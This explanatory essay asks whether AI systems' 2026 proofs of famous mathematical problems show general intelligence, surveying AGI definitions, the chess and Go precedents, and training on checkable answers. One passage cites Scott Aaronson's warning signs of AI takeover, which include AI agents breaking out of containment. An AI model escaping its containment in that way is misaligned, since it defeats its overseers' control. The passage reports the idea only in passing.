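# Would mastering mathematics amount to artificial general intelligence, and how far does it carry over to physics?

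## What it would mean for one skill to imply general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work people can do. A narrow system is the opposite case: its makers built or trained it for one kind of task, such as playing chess or proving theorems in geometry. Mathematical research is hard to place between the two. It is a single line of work, but very few people can do it, and many take it as a sign of a strong mind in general. In the autumn of 2026 AI systems solved some of its most famous open problems:

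- On September 8, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem by showing that the equations for the flow of fluids can sometimes "blow up", or break down, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports.
- On October 6, OpenAI posted 722 papers in 372 groups, the yield of about 4,000 problems that it had given to a model, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026).
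- On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of the prime numbers, which he had found with the company's model Claude.

It is much less clear what this implies about everything else people do with their minds. "General intelligence" has several definitions, and a skill can "imply" it in several senses.

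### The systems and their proofs

All these results rely on language models. A language model is a program that learns from an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next. Its developers then train it further to follow instructions and work through problems step by step. An agent is a language model that is connected to tools like code and web search and works through many steps on its own.

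The amount of machinery and human help behind each result varies a lot. OpenAI used 10,000 agents for 88 hours on Navier–Stokes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026). Dent (2026) writes in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the October results came from one prompt to one agent. Alpöge spent months guiding Claude, according to Quanta's coverage, which Torres (2026) relays in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

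Anyone rating the intelligence behind a proof must first decide whether to rate the model, the model with its tools, or the whole group of agents together with the mathematician directing them. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a proposal from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recommend rating the whole system, including its built-in tools. They acknowledge the awkward consequence that a model's measured intelligence then depends on the software around it. By the same standard, a person would count as more intelligent with a calculator than without one.

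Researchers usually measure models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which is better. An open problem can't saturate, but it is difficult to know whether an answer to it is right.

For the Riemann hypothesis the answer was a formal proof. An ordinary proof is an argument that other mathematicians read and judge. A formal proof spells out every step in a language that a program can check, and Lean is such a language together with its checker. Its users maintain a shared library of definitions and theorems, Mathlib. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified Alpöge's proof a day after its release and lists four checks:

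1. The formal statement means what number theorists mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Experts had already vetted it as part of Mathlib.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran all 17 million lines without errors.
3. The code proves that statement and not some similar-looking one. Two independent tools made the comparison.
4. The proof is valid. Several checkers, some of them written by outsiders in other programming languages, accepted it.

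The mathematician Michael Rubinstein repeated the exercise on his university's computers. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that a second, independently written checker went through 1,484,729 declarations without finding an error. Such a check gives about as much certainty as mathematics allows but, as Torres points out, it doesn't explain why the theorem is true.

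### How a perfect mathematician fares under each definition

On September 6, two days before the Navier–Stokes announcement, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia posted that AGI had arrived, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in mind. Hours later, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*.

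The lack of an agreed definition is an old problem. Burnell and colleagues trace the term "artificial general intelligence" to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who meant systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and can replace people wherever a task needs human intelligence. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, coined it again in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel, without knowing of Gubrud's paper. The book's definition instead required self-understanding, self-control, and the ability to learn to solve problems unknown when the system was created.

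A perfect mathematician would be a system that could prove or refute any mathematical statement that has a proof or a refutation. If its observers knew nothing else about it, whether it counted as an AGI would depend on which definition they used.

In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) reviewed nine earlier definitions of AGI and replaced the single threshold with a grid. Its rows are levels of performance. An Emerging system only has to match an unskilled person. The higher levels compare the system with skilled adults: Competent means at least the 50th percentile, Expert the 90th, Exceptional the 99th, and Superhuman better than everyone. The two columns are Narrow, for a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, and General, for a wide range of non-physical tasks that must include learning new skills.

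The perfect mathematician is Superhuman at mathematics, but whether it belongs under Narrow or General depends on what else it can do. Two systems that prove the same theorems can therefore get different ratings. A purpose-built theorem prover belongs under Narrow, with the chess computer Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo. A language model that also writes letters and plans holidays belongs under General, at whatever level it reaches on *most* cognitive tasks, and its mathematics counts as just one very strong skill. A system can also be General while weak at mathematics. Morris and colleagues put the language models of 2023 in the General column as "Emerging AGI" and named mathematics among their weak spots.

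Some critics reject classifying systems as either narrow or general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, treat generality as a matter of degree. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such criteria, describes their alternative as five levels based on the number and diversity of tasks an agent masters. A perfect mathematician would presumably rank above a chess engine, since mathematics contains many kinds of task, but still far below the top level.

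Other definitions depend on how many human tasks an AI can do. Todd compares several in *Do we already have AGI?* The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton requires AI to be at least as good as people at nearly all cognitive tasks, while OpenAI requires autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Proving theorems is a small part of either set of tasks, so a perfect mathematician would fail both definitions unless its skill carried over to the rest. In spring 2026, Todd granted that models were already expert at mathematical questions with known answers. He denied that they were AGI because they did worse than almost anyone at projects lasting more than a couple of days, visual navigation, dealing with people trying to cheat them, and learning from long experience. The list is already dated, as any such list is within months, but his argument holds as long as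 at least one item still applies.

The most precise answer comes from *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), whose 33 authors include Marcus. The paper counts an AI as an AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult, and turns this definition into a score. The score covers ten broad abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a standard theory of human abilities that psychologists derived from a century of statistical work on test results. Mathematics is one of these abilities, each of which counts for 10% of the total. The other nine are working memory (holding things in mind for the moment), long-term memory storage, memory retrieval, sight, hearing, literacy, general knowledge, speed, and on-the-spot reasoning about unfamiliar problems.

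Perfect mathematical ability therefore earns 10%. A generous marker could add more, since Hendrycks and colleagues say that advanced problems also involve on-the-spot reasoning. Full marks for deduction and induction would add 6 points, working memory for text another 2, and quick arithmetic 1, for a total of 19%.

The scale also has a ceiling, because it compares AI with an educated adult. Its mathematics tests stop at calculus, and GPT-5 already had the full 10% for mathematics in 2025, so no advance in mathematics in 2026 could have raised its score. GPT-5 scored 57% overall, up from GPT-4's 27%, but got nothing for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new things and retain them. In August 2026, that 57% was still the newest score on the web page where Hendrycks and colleagues present the framework, so the models that produced the autumn's proofs have no published score.

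*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that an arithmetic mean treats abilities as if they could compensate for one another, so a high score in one can hide the total absence of another. A system that scores 100 in one ability and 0 in the other nine has an arithmetic mean of 10 but a geometric mean (the tenth root of the product) of 0. GPT-5, which scores 0 on memory, would also have a geometric mean of 0, which seems too harsh for such a useful system. Hendrycks and colleagues concede much of the objection. They say that a system with a total of 90% but no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the score for each ability along with the total.

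Burnell and colleagues compare a system with a representative sample of adults on ten faculties and report ten separate results instead of a total. Mathematics would fall under reasoning and problem solving rather than count as its own faculty. The other faculties include perception, attention, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and social cognition. They expect a system with a serious weakness in even one faculty to be unable to do some real-world tasks that most people can do, however strong it is in the others.

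In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over some range of tasks, given what it knew at the start and how much practice it had. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice on tasks that neither could foresee, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. Skill is only the output of this process, and a developer can produce almost any amount of it with enough built-in knowledge or training data.

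On this view, the perfect mathematician's theorems don't even establish that it is intelligent *at mathematics* until we know what it took to train it. A good reply is that nobody can practise on the solution to an unsolved problem. First Proof, a challenge in February 2026, consisted of ten research questions that models were unlikely to have met in training, and AI systems solved more than half, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*. So the models do generalise within mathematics, but that doesn't show how far they generalise outside it. ARC-AGI-3, a test in the spirit of Chollet's definition, puts a model in unfamiliar environments where it has to work out what to do. In the spring of 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on it and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Later models have done better, but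 for a while at least, AI systems could do research mathematics while failing almost completely at learning a new environment.

None of these definitions counts mastery of mathematics alone as general intelligence. They differ on what is missing: more tasks, other faculties, or information about how the system was trained. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares families of AGI definitions, identifies another gap in the ten-ability definition, which doesn't state whether performing well on request is enough. Solving problems that people supply doesn't show that a system would find problems of its own.

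### AGI in a field

That gap matters even to someone who cares only about mathematics. AGI in a field is AI that can do everything the field's experts do. They solve problems they are given, but they also choose which questions to ask and form the concepts needed to ask them.

*Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) presents an idea related to AGI in a field. It adds a "Broad" column to the Morris grid, between Narrow and General, for systems that reach expert level in some skills and also perform adequately on general tasks. AGI in a field has a stricter requirement within its field and none outside it.

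A perfect mathematician would not necessarily be generally intelligent, because it could answer every question put to it without ever judging which statements are worth proving. People and machines still divided the work roughly this way in late November 2026. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes human researchers as setting the agenda, supplying the first strategies and interpreting the output.

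The line is less clear in practice. In October 2025 a group of mathematicians used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that writes and improves programs, to search for large values of a quantity related to the ways of shuffling a deck of cards. When they studied the short program it produced, they found that it was building enormous higher-dimensional cubes inside a structure that specialists had studied for fifty years, according to Quanta Magazine. The mathematicians hadn't asked for cubes, but they noticed them and saw that they mattered, and an AGI in mathematics would have to do that as well.

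An argument from the autumn's results to general intelligence has to show both that solving famous problems implies mastery of mathematics and that mastery of mathematics implies the ability to do everything else.

### Entailment, evidence and cause

People also mean different things by "imply." Someone who says that mastery of mathematics implies AGI may be making any of three claims, each of which needs a different kind of support.

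The boldest claim is **entailment**, that only a general intelligence could master mathematics. Researchers call such a task AGI-complete. The claim covers every possible system, so a single narrow system that mastered mathematics would refute it. Chess was an earlier candidate, but Deep Blue beat the world champion and could do nothing else. Another was the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in written conversation. Morris and colleagues dismiss it as a criterion because language models already pass some versions of it. Marcus proposed a list of five tasks, one of which was to convert ordinary mathematical proofs into symbolic form. Morris and colleagues write that failing some of these tasks may show that a system isn't an AGI, but that it is unclear whether passing them shows that it is.

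Whether mastering mathematics implies AGI also depends on how AGI is defined. If the definition includes hearing and rhythm, as it does for Hendrycks and colleagues, the claim is false, because a deaf system could prove every theorem. The claim is interesting only if AGI means something more like the capacity to reason about anything. The main disagreement is then whether research mathematics, with its borrowed ideas and its need for judgement, requires that capacity or whether a sufficiently good specialist could manage without it.

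The **evidence** reading is weaker and easier to defend: mastery of mathematics makes it more likely that a system is general. Write $M$ for "masters mathematics" and $G$ for "is generally intelligent". Bayes' rule then gives

$$\frac{P(G\mid M)}{P(\text{not }G\mid M)}=\frac{P(G)}{P(\text{not }G)}\times\frac{P(M\mid G)}{P(M\mid \text{not }G)}.$$

Learning that a system has mastered mathematics multiplies the odds that it is general by how much more often general systems master mathematics than other systems do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the odds start at 1 to 4, and that 90% of general systems would master mathematics but only 30% of the others would. The probability that the system is general then rises from 20% to 43%. If developers find a way to train mathematics directly, so that 80% of the non-general systems master it too, the probability rises only to 22%.

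The dispute over checkable answers is almost entirely about that last percentage. If a program can mark a model's proofs automatically, the model can practise without limit, so its mastery of mathematics may reflect the automatic marking more than general intelligence.

Comparisons across fields also bear on the evidence reading. Epoch AI's *AI in math* gives scores from an index that the research organisation builds from many benchmarks. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics and led overall with 166, but in software engineering it scored 164, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. That the leader in mathematics also led overall fits the idea of a common ability, but the change in the order of the top two in programming, a field close to mathematics, gives sceptics a reason to doubt it. Physics is a harder test of the evidence reading than programming. It is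 also a direct one, because a system can be given physics problems, which leaves little need to infer its ability in physics from its mathematics.

The **cause** reading is that working on mathematics helps to produce general intelligence. Jeremy Avigad, who directs an institute for computer-aided mathematical reasoning at Carnegie Mellon University, told Quanta Magazine that companies are interested in mathematics because people are recognising that the key to general intelligence is to combine the insights of machine learning with the precision of mathematics.

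Researchers can test a claim like this by training one of two identical copies of a model on mathematics, then comparing both copies on unrelated tasks. If the trained copy does better, the skill has transferred. Without this comparison, it is easy to mistake mathematical skill that is only a sign of broader ability for a cause of it. Larger models with better training tend to improve at mathematics and many other things together, and this would happen even if neither improvement contributed to the other.

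A superb mathematical system might also lead to AGI indirectly, by helping people design better AI that is general even though the original system never was. Todd makes a similar argument about AI that can automate AI research, which he thinks could lead to fully general AI soon afterwards. Someone who holds this view can believe that the proofs of 2026 brought AGI closer while denying that mastery of mathematics implies general intelligence.

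## The case that mastering mathematics takes general intelligence

The claim that only a general intelligence could master mathematics rests on a short argument:

1. Research mathematics takes planning, judgement, memory, self-correction and new ideas.
2. These are general abilities. People use the same ones to run a company, design an experiment or write a novel.
3. So anything that can do research mathematics has the abilities that the rest of intellectual work requires.

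The first premise is very plausible when the mathematician is a person. An exam question has a known solution that fits into the time allowed, but an open problem comes with no such guarantee. Pierre de Fermat wrote around 1637 that $a^n+b^n=c^n$ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when $n$ is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles finished a proof in 1994, using modular forms, Galois representations and other theory unknown in Fermat's lifetime. Someone who works on a problem like that has to choose an approach, judge after six months whether it deserves another year, remember what failed and why, catch their own mistakes, and perhaps invent a concept. Terence Tao, a Fields medalist, made a similar point about the Riemann hypothesis in a March 2026 interview quoted by Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. He said mathematicians prize the hypothesis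 partly because they expect a proof to need a new type of mathematics or a new link between distant areas.

### From people to machines

It is harder to show that a machine would need the same abilities. In principle, a very simple program can prove any provable theorem by writing out all possible chains of deductions, shortest first, until one ends in the theorem. But if 50 deductions are possible at each step, there are about $10^{34}$ chains of 20 steps, and most interesting proofs are far longer, so no computer will ever find those proofs this way.

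The claim therefore has to be about systems that master mathematics with an amount of computing that somebody could buy. Such a system needs a way to avoid nearly all the useless chains of inference. People use judgement for this. A machine might too, or it might use a trick that works on only one kind of formula. In 1996 EQP, a program written by William McCune at Argonne National Laboratory, proved the Robbins conjecture, a question about the axioms of Boolean algebra that had been open since the 1930s. It did so by searching mechanically through equations, and nobody took it for a general intelligence. Solving one problem that suits mechanical search is far from mastering all of mathematics, but anyone who argues that mastery takes general intelligence needs a reason to think that such tricks won't be enough.

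The second premise has a similar weakness. Someone who can plan a proof can usually plan a wedding, because the same brain makes both plans. In a machine, the ability to choose a promising lemma might be a habit formed on millions of lemmas, and useless for planning a wedding. Williams takes seriously the possibility that AI models could solve the toughest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding or produce a podcast.

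The rarity of mathematical skill is weak evidence that it takes general intelligence. The few people who can do research mathematics tend to be clever in other ways, but what is hard for people is a poor guide to what is hard for machines. Evolution shaped human brains for seeing, moving and living in groups, so a toddler recognises a starfish from any angle but can't multiply two four-digit numbers. Computers could multiply from the beginning and took decades to recognise the starfish. Nobody knew in advance whether theorem-proving would be as easy for them as multiplication.

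### What people said in advance

The argument is much older than the results of 2026, and the test used to be easier. In 2013 the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers and the computer scientist Mohan Ganesalingam had a program that could solve only problems routine enough to need no ideas. A program that could find proofs of the Sylow theorems would then have been impressive evidence of progress towards general AI. These theorems, taught in a first course on group theory, include the result that if $p^k$ is the largest power of a prime $p$ that divides the size of a finite group, then the group contains a smaller group of exactly $p^k$ elements. The proofs are short but ingenious. This test no longer works, because a language model can recite the proofs from textbooks, which it can't do for unsolved problems.

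A more demanding test is whether an AI can solve any mathematical problem that fits on a sheet of paper and that a team of Fields medallists could solve. This leaves out research taste, since the AI doesn't have to come up with good problems itself. Even so, the task seemed to require AGI until recently. Explaining jokes also seemed to require AGI until about 2022, when language models began to do it.

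Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, thinks people should stand by such predictions. A week after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, recalled what he and his most sceptical colleagues would have said twenty years earlier about an AI takeover. They thought there would be plenty of warning signs, and that the time to panic would be when those signs appeared. Examples were AI agents breaking out of containment and AIs solving major mathematical problems, even the Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. He describes his present view as the sceptical position of 2006, updated for the news. He has no patience with people who respond to each success by naming another feat that would really convince them. He instead asks how the past few weeks' news would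 have looked twenty years ago, and is sure it would have looked like the start of a "Singularity", a runaway acceleration of AI.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime advocate of AI safety, reacted similarly to the Riemann proof. Williams quotes him calling it the one mathematical result that people had named in advance as the "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI".

Aaronson is right that a prediction made in advance protects people from their own excuses. But a prediction from 2006 about what a proof would mean also contained a guess about how a machine would find it. If the guess was wrong, it is reasonable to revise the inference. Moving the goalposts is dishonest when the only thing that has changed is that the machine succeeded. It is fine when someone has looked at the machine and learned that the feat doesn't take what everyone thought it took. (Aaronson's case doesn't depend on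 mathematics alone, since his list of warning signs also included agents escaping their containment.)

### How much a success should change one's mind

On the weaker reading, mastering mathematics is evidence of general intelligence, because a system without general intelligence would be unlikely to do it. The strength of the argument then depends almost entirely on how unlikely that is.

Take the same starting figures as before, a 20% chance that the system is general and a 90% chance that a general system would succeed. If a non-general system would succeed only 5% of the time, the result is

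$$P(\text{general}\mid\text{success})=\frac{0.2\times 0.9}{0.2\times 0.9+0.8\times 0.05}=\frac{0.18}{0.22}\approx 82\%.$$

If a non-general system would succeed half the time, the same success gives

$$P(\text{general}\mid\text{success})=\frac{0.18}{0.18+0.8\times 0.5}=\frac{0.18}{0.58}\approx 31\%.$$

Two people can therefore agree about the proofs and the starting odds and still reach 82% and 31%, because they disagree about what narrow systems can do.

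The Riemann proof was surprising, but that doesn't settle whether mastering mathematics takes general intelligence. Williams notes that Tao had recently speculated about an AI-assisted proof in 2050, and that superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting competitions, had given a 10% chance that AI would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year. But if people didn't expect the proof from any system, it may have been just as unexpected from a general system as from a narrow one, in which case it is only weak evidence for either.

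Proving many theorems is weaker evidence of general intelligence than it may seem, because the successes aren't independent. If they were, and each multiplied the odds by 1.8, as in the second set of numbers, ten successes would multiply the odds by about 357 and raise the probability from 20% to almost 99%. But if there is some narrow route to mathematical skill, a system that has found it will solve problem after problem, and the tenth proof will add hardly any evidence to the first. Success at a very different kind of task would be stronger evidence than another proof.

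### Chess and Go

People have made this argument about other skills before, and it failed. In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, three founders of AI research, wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that no program built just for chess would ever beat everyone. He expected that any program that could do so would be a general intelligence, as temperamental as a person, and might say it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. In the calculation above, this means that a non-general system's chance of success is about zero, so success would prove generality.

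In 1996 the IBM computer Deep Blue won a game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but lost the match. Soon afterwards the computer scientist Ernest Davis wrote in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that events had thoroughly disproved Hofstadter's prediction. Deep Blue had no knowledge of poetry and very little of chess. It couldn't work out that a bishop on a black square will never reach a white one, because bishops move diagonally. It could only produce extremely good next moves. Davis still thought Hofstadter was right about something deeper, because Kasparov had won by stepping back from the game, working out the machine's weaknesses and exploiting them. A year later that was no longer enough, and Deep Blue won the rematch by 3½ to 2½ (Friedel 2026, *Kasparov on machine intelligence*). Experts had not expected this. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997)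 admits telling an AI class only the year before that computers would need many more years to challenge the best players.

"My God, I used to think chess required thought," Hofstadter said in 1996, according to The Spokesman-Review. He had concluded that a machine can play chess without deep thinking, much as one can fly without flapping one's wings. He had changed his mind about chess but not about intelligence. He was moving the goalposts, but he was justified because anybody could see how Deep Blue worked.

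Go was the next candidate, and many AI researchers thought it called for more humanlike thinking than chess, according to *Computer Go*. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told The New York Times that a computer might need a hundred years to beat people at it. The newspaper added that such a victory would be a sign of AI becoming "as good as the real thing", as Smithsonian Magazine recalls. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the top players in 2016 and 2017. The 1997 article's author then gave much of the credit to people in a piece headlined *To Beat Go Champion, Google’s Program Needed a Human Army*.

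Go is the more troubling precedent for the argument, because AlphaGo had what can fairly be called judgement as well as the ability to calculate. One of its neural networks proposed promising moves, another estimated who was winning, and a search used both to choose which moves to explore. AlphaGo's judgement was better than any human player's, but it was of no use for anything except Go. Its successor AlphaZero learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi from their rules alone, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. So a system can have one of the abilities in the first premise without having that ability in general, and in that case the second premise fails.

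The usual reply is that mathematics is much less confined than a board game. A chess player chooses among about 35 legal moves with everything relevant on the board, whereas a mathematician can bring in any definition, object or result from any other field. Chess also takes a lot of calculation and has little deep structure to discover, while in many parts of mathematics most of the work is finding the structure. These differences make it unlikely that a system like Deep Blue could master mathematics, but they less clearly rule out one like AlphaGo. Proving a theorem in Lean resembles a one-player game in which each deduction is a move and the player wins when the checker accepts the proof, except that there are infinitely many moves to choose from.

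### Specialised provers and general models

Several companies have built provers that way. Google DeepMind's 2024 system, AlphaGeometry, has two parts. A deduction engine derives everything that follows from a figure by fixed rules. If that doesn't produce a proof, a language model trained on 100 million synthetic proofs suggests adding a point or line to the figure, and the engine tries again. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the main contest for school students, but it can't solve other kinds of problems.

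AlphaProof, from the same company, applies AlphaZero's method to Lean. In July 2024, AlphaProof and an improved AlphaGeometry solved four of that year's six Olympiad problems. People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and some solutions took up to three days, while contestants get nine hours for all six problems. Aristotle, a system from the start-up Harmonic, solved five of the six problems at the 2025 Olympiad. It combines a search for Lean proofs, a language model that drafts an argument in words and breaks it into lemmas, and a separate geometry solver.

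In the same summer of 2025, however, experimental language models from OpenAI and Google also solved five of the six problems, and they wrote their proofs in ordinary English. Specialised and general systems did equally well on school problems, but the most famous results of 2026 came from general models.

This makes mathematics look quite different from chess. The models behind these results can also discuss poetry and explain why a bishop stays on squares of one colour. Hofstadter's prediction was wrong about chess, but it comes close to what happened in mathematics, except for the temperament he predicted.

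#### The unit-distance disproof

The clearest example is a result OpenAI (2026) announced on May 20. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly 1 apart. Points in a row give $n-1$ pairs, and a square grid gives about $2n$.

Erdős did better by choosing a longer distance within the grid and then shrinking the whole grid until that distance became 1. Take the distance $\sqrt{65}$. Since $65=1^2+8^2=4^2+7^2$, one can get from a grid point to another at this distance by going 1 across and 8 up, or 4 across and 7 up, or by swapping the two numbers or reversing a direction. That makes 16 neighbours for every point far enough from the edge. The distance $\sqrt{1105}$ gives 32, because $1105=65\times 17$ and each new prime factor of the right kind doubles the number. The best choice of distance yields about

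$$n^{1+C/\log\log n}$$

pairs for some constant $C$. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, so this is only just faster than growth in proportion to $n$. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, and for almost 80 years most experts agreed.

OpenAI's model proved them wrong. The grid method uses the Gaussian integers, the numbers $a+bi$ with whole $a$ and $b$. It works because a prime like 5 splits there into $(2+i)(2-i)$, and each choice between the two factors leads to different points at the same distance. The model replaced the Gaussian integers with more complicated number systems that have more symmetries. To show that suitable systems exist, it used infinite class field towers and Golod–Shafarevich theory, which are well known to specialists in algebraic number theory, but nobody had expected them to matter for points in a plane. For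 infinitely many $n$, this gives arrangements of $n$ points with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs at the same distance, where $\delta$ is a fixed positive number. Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that $\delta$ can be 0.014.

The exponent 0.014 is so small that $n^{0.014}$ doesn't reach 2 until $n$ is about $3\times 10^{21}$. Trying out arrangements of points by computer could never have revealed the effect, so a geometry equivalent of Deep Blue would not have helped. Arul Shankar, a number theorist, took the paper as evidence that current models can have "original ingenious ideas". The paper used old tools to make a new link between two fields, and such a link is one of the two things Tao expected of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

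OpenAI describes the system as a general-purpose reasoning model. Nobody had trained it specifically for mathematics, given it software for searching through proof strategies or aimed it at this problem. The company was testing it on a batch of Erdős problems that included the conjecture. *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, said the model produced the solution without human input and that the company had not fine-tuned it to solve mathematical problems. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* calls it a language model trained for general reasoning.

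Bubeck added that in some of his own proofs he had found it exhausting to keep so many things in mind and make them all fit, and he thinks AI has a definite advantage there. But he thinks the models have a weak grasp of why they are doing what they are doing. He said he works on a problem as part of a broader programme, whereas "these models don't have broader agendas". If he is right, the model settled a famous conjecture with an excellent memory and a new idea, but without one kind of judgement that human mathematicians rely on. In that case, either research mathematics requires fewer abilities than the first premise lists, or solving a given problem is only part of research mathematics.

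#### The autumn results

The October release makes it hard to believe that the unit-distance proof was a lucky hit. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count solutions or partial solutions in most broad areas of mathematics. Only 78 of the 372 results are counterexamples, which are sometimes easier to find by search than a general proof is. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of OpenAI's best chatbot subscription, which they put very roughly at $100 to $1,000. That is too little computing for brute force. However, the model made progress on only about one in eleven of the problems it tried.

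OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes these results to an "internal frontier model", which could have had extra training in mathematics. The unit-distance problem is therefore the best-supported case of a model achieving such a result without special preparation.

The two most famous proofs are weaker evidence of what a model can do on its own. The Navier–Stokes proof took at least $15 million in computing, by Aaronson's estimate, and everyone involved agrees that it built on an approach by two human mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. For the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting to one in which two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). The mathematician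 Steven Strogatz called the pair "a very skilled AI jockey riding a very fast AI horse", according to Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026). Even if research mathematics requires general abilities, some of those used in this proof may have been Alpöge's.

### Which came first

The language models of 2023 could already write essays and computer programs when mathematics was still one of their weak spots. Their successors kept that breadth and became very good at mathematics too. If mastering mathematics produced general intelligence, we would expect the opposite order, in which a theorem prover gets better at theorems and then begins to write decent letters, but this never happened with AlphaGeometry.

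The history suggests that models became good at mathematics because they were general. This partly supports the argument that mathematics takes general intelligence, since it is what one would expect if hard mathematics draws on abilities that a system acquires by learning about everything. But it also makes proofs less informative about whether a model is general, because that can be tested directly. Anyone can see that Claude does many kinds of work by giving it that work, without needing it to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Direct tests also show where models fail, as they did in the unfamiliar environments of ARC-AGI-3 in the spring of 2026. A general-purpose model isn't necessarily a general intelligence, because it can attempt nearly anything and still be brilliant at some things and poor at others.

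Breadth may not explain the success at all. General models have had far more money, data and computing power than any specialised prover, and a prover with the same resources might have done as well. The breadth that mattered may also be narrower than it looks. Having read the literature of both fields, as few people have, helps in connecting number theory with points in a plane, but that breadth is within mathematics and wouldn't help much with other tasks, such as dealing with the caterer.

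Quanta Magazine names Harmonic, Axiom Math, Logical Intelligence and Math Inc. among the start-ups that focus on mathematics. Avigad had companies like these in mind when he said that mathematical precision is part of the key to general intelligence. The past three years provide only weak evidence against his view that the influence runs from mathematics to generality, because developers changed so much else at the same time.

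Calling a model "general" can also mislead readers about how it learned mathematics. Developers teach models to reason largely by having them practise on problems whose answers a program can check, and many of these are mathematical. A model that nobody tuned specifically for mathematics may still have spent much of its training on it.

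## The case that mathematics is special because its answers can be checked

If models succeed in mathematics because they practise on problems that a program can mark, they may not do as well at work that can't be marked this way. Jacob Hilton, who researches AI alignment theory, built a forecast on this idea in *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* (2025). He finds it plausible that for several years around 2030, AI will be vastly better than people at mathematics and other formal subjects but still worse at most white-collar jobs. In this scenario, world economic growth would stay below 10% a year, though he adds that AI could still greatly disrupt labour markets.

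Hilton uses "vastly superhuman" to mean that an AI can formally prove or refute, within a couple of hours, a statement that a human mathematician could settle informally with about ten years' work. He thought this was a serious possibility within four to eight years, so between 2029 and 2033.

If he is right, mathematics isn't AGI-complete, and a proof is only weak evidence that the system behind it is general.

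### Learning from a checker

The training method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It repeats a short cycle:

1. The model gets a problem and writes many attempts at it. It chooses its words partly at random, so the attempts differ.
2. A checker gives each attempt a mark, 1 for right and 0 for wrong. If the problem has a numerical answer, the checker compares numbers. If it calls for a formal proof, the checker runs Lean.
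3. The training program adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so that attempts with above-average marks become more likely and the others less likely.
4. The adjusted model gets the next problem.

Nobody has to show the model a solution. In supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, the model imitates worked examples, so somebody must be able to produce them.

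In a simple version of step 3, the change in the parameters $\theta$ is proportional to

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}(r_i-\bar r)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i\mid x).$$

Here $x$ is the problem, $y_i$ is the $i$-th of $N$ attempts, $r_i$ is its mark and $\bar r$ is the average mark. The model writes that attempt with probability $\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$, and the gradient $\nabla_\theta$ gives the direction to change the parameters $\theta$ to make the attempt more likely.

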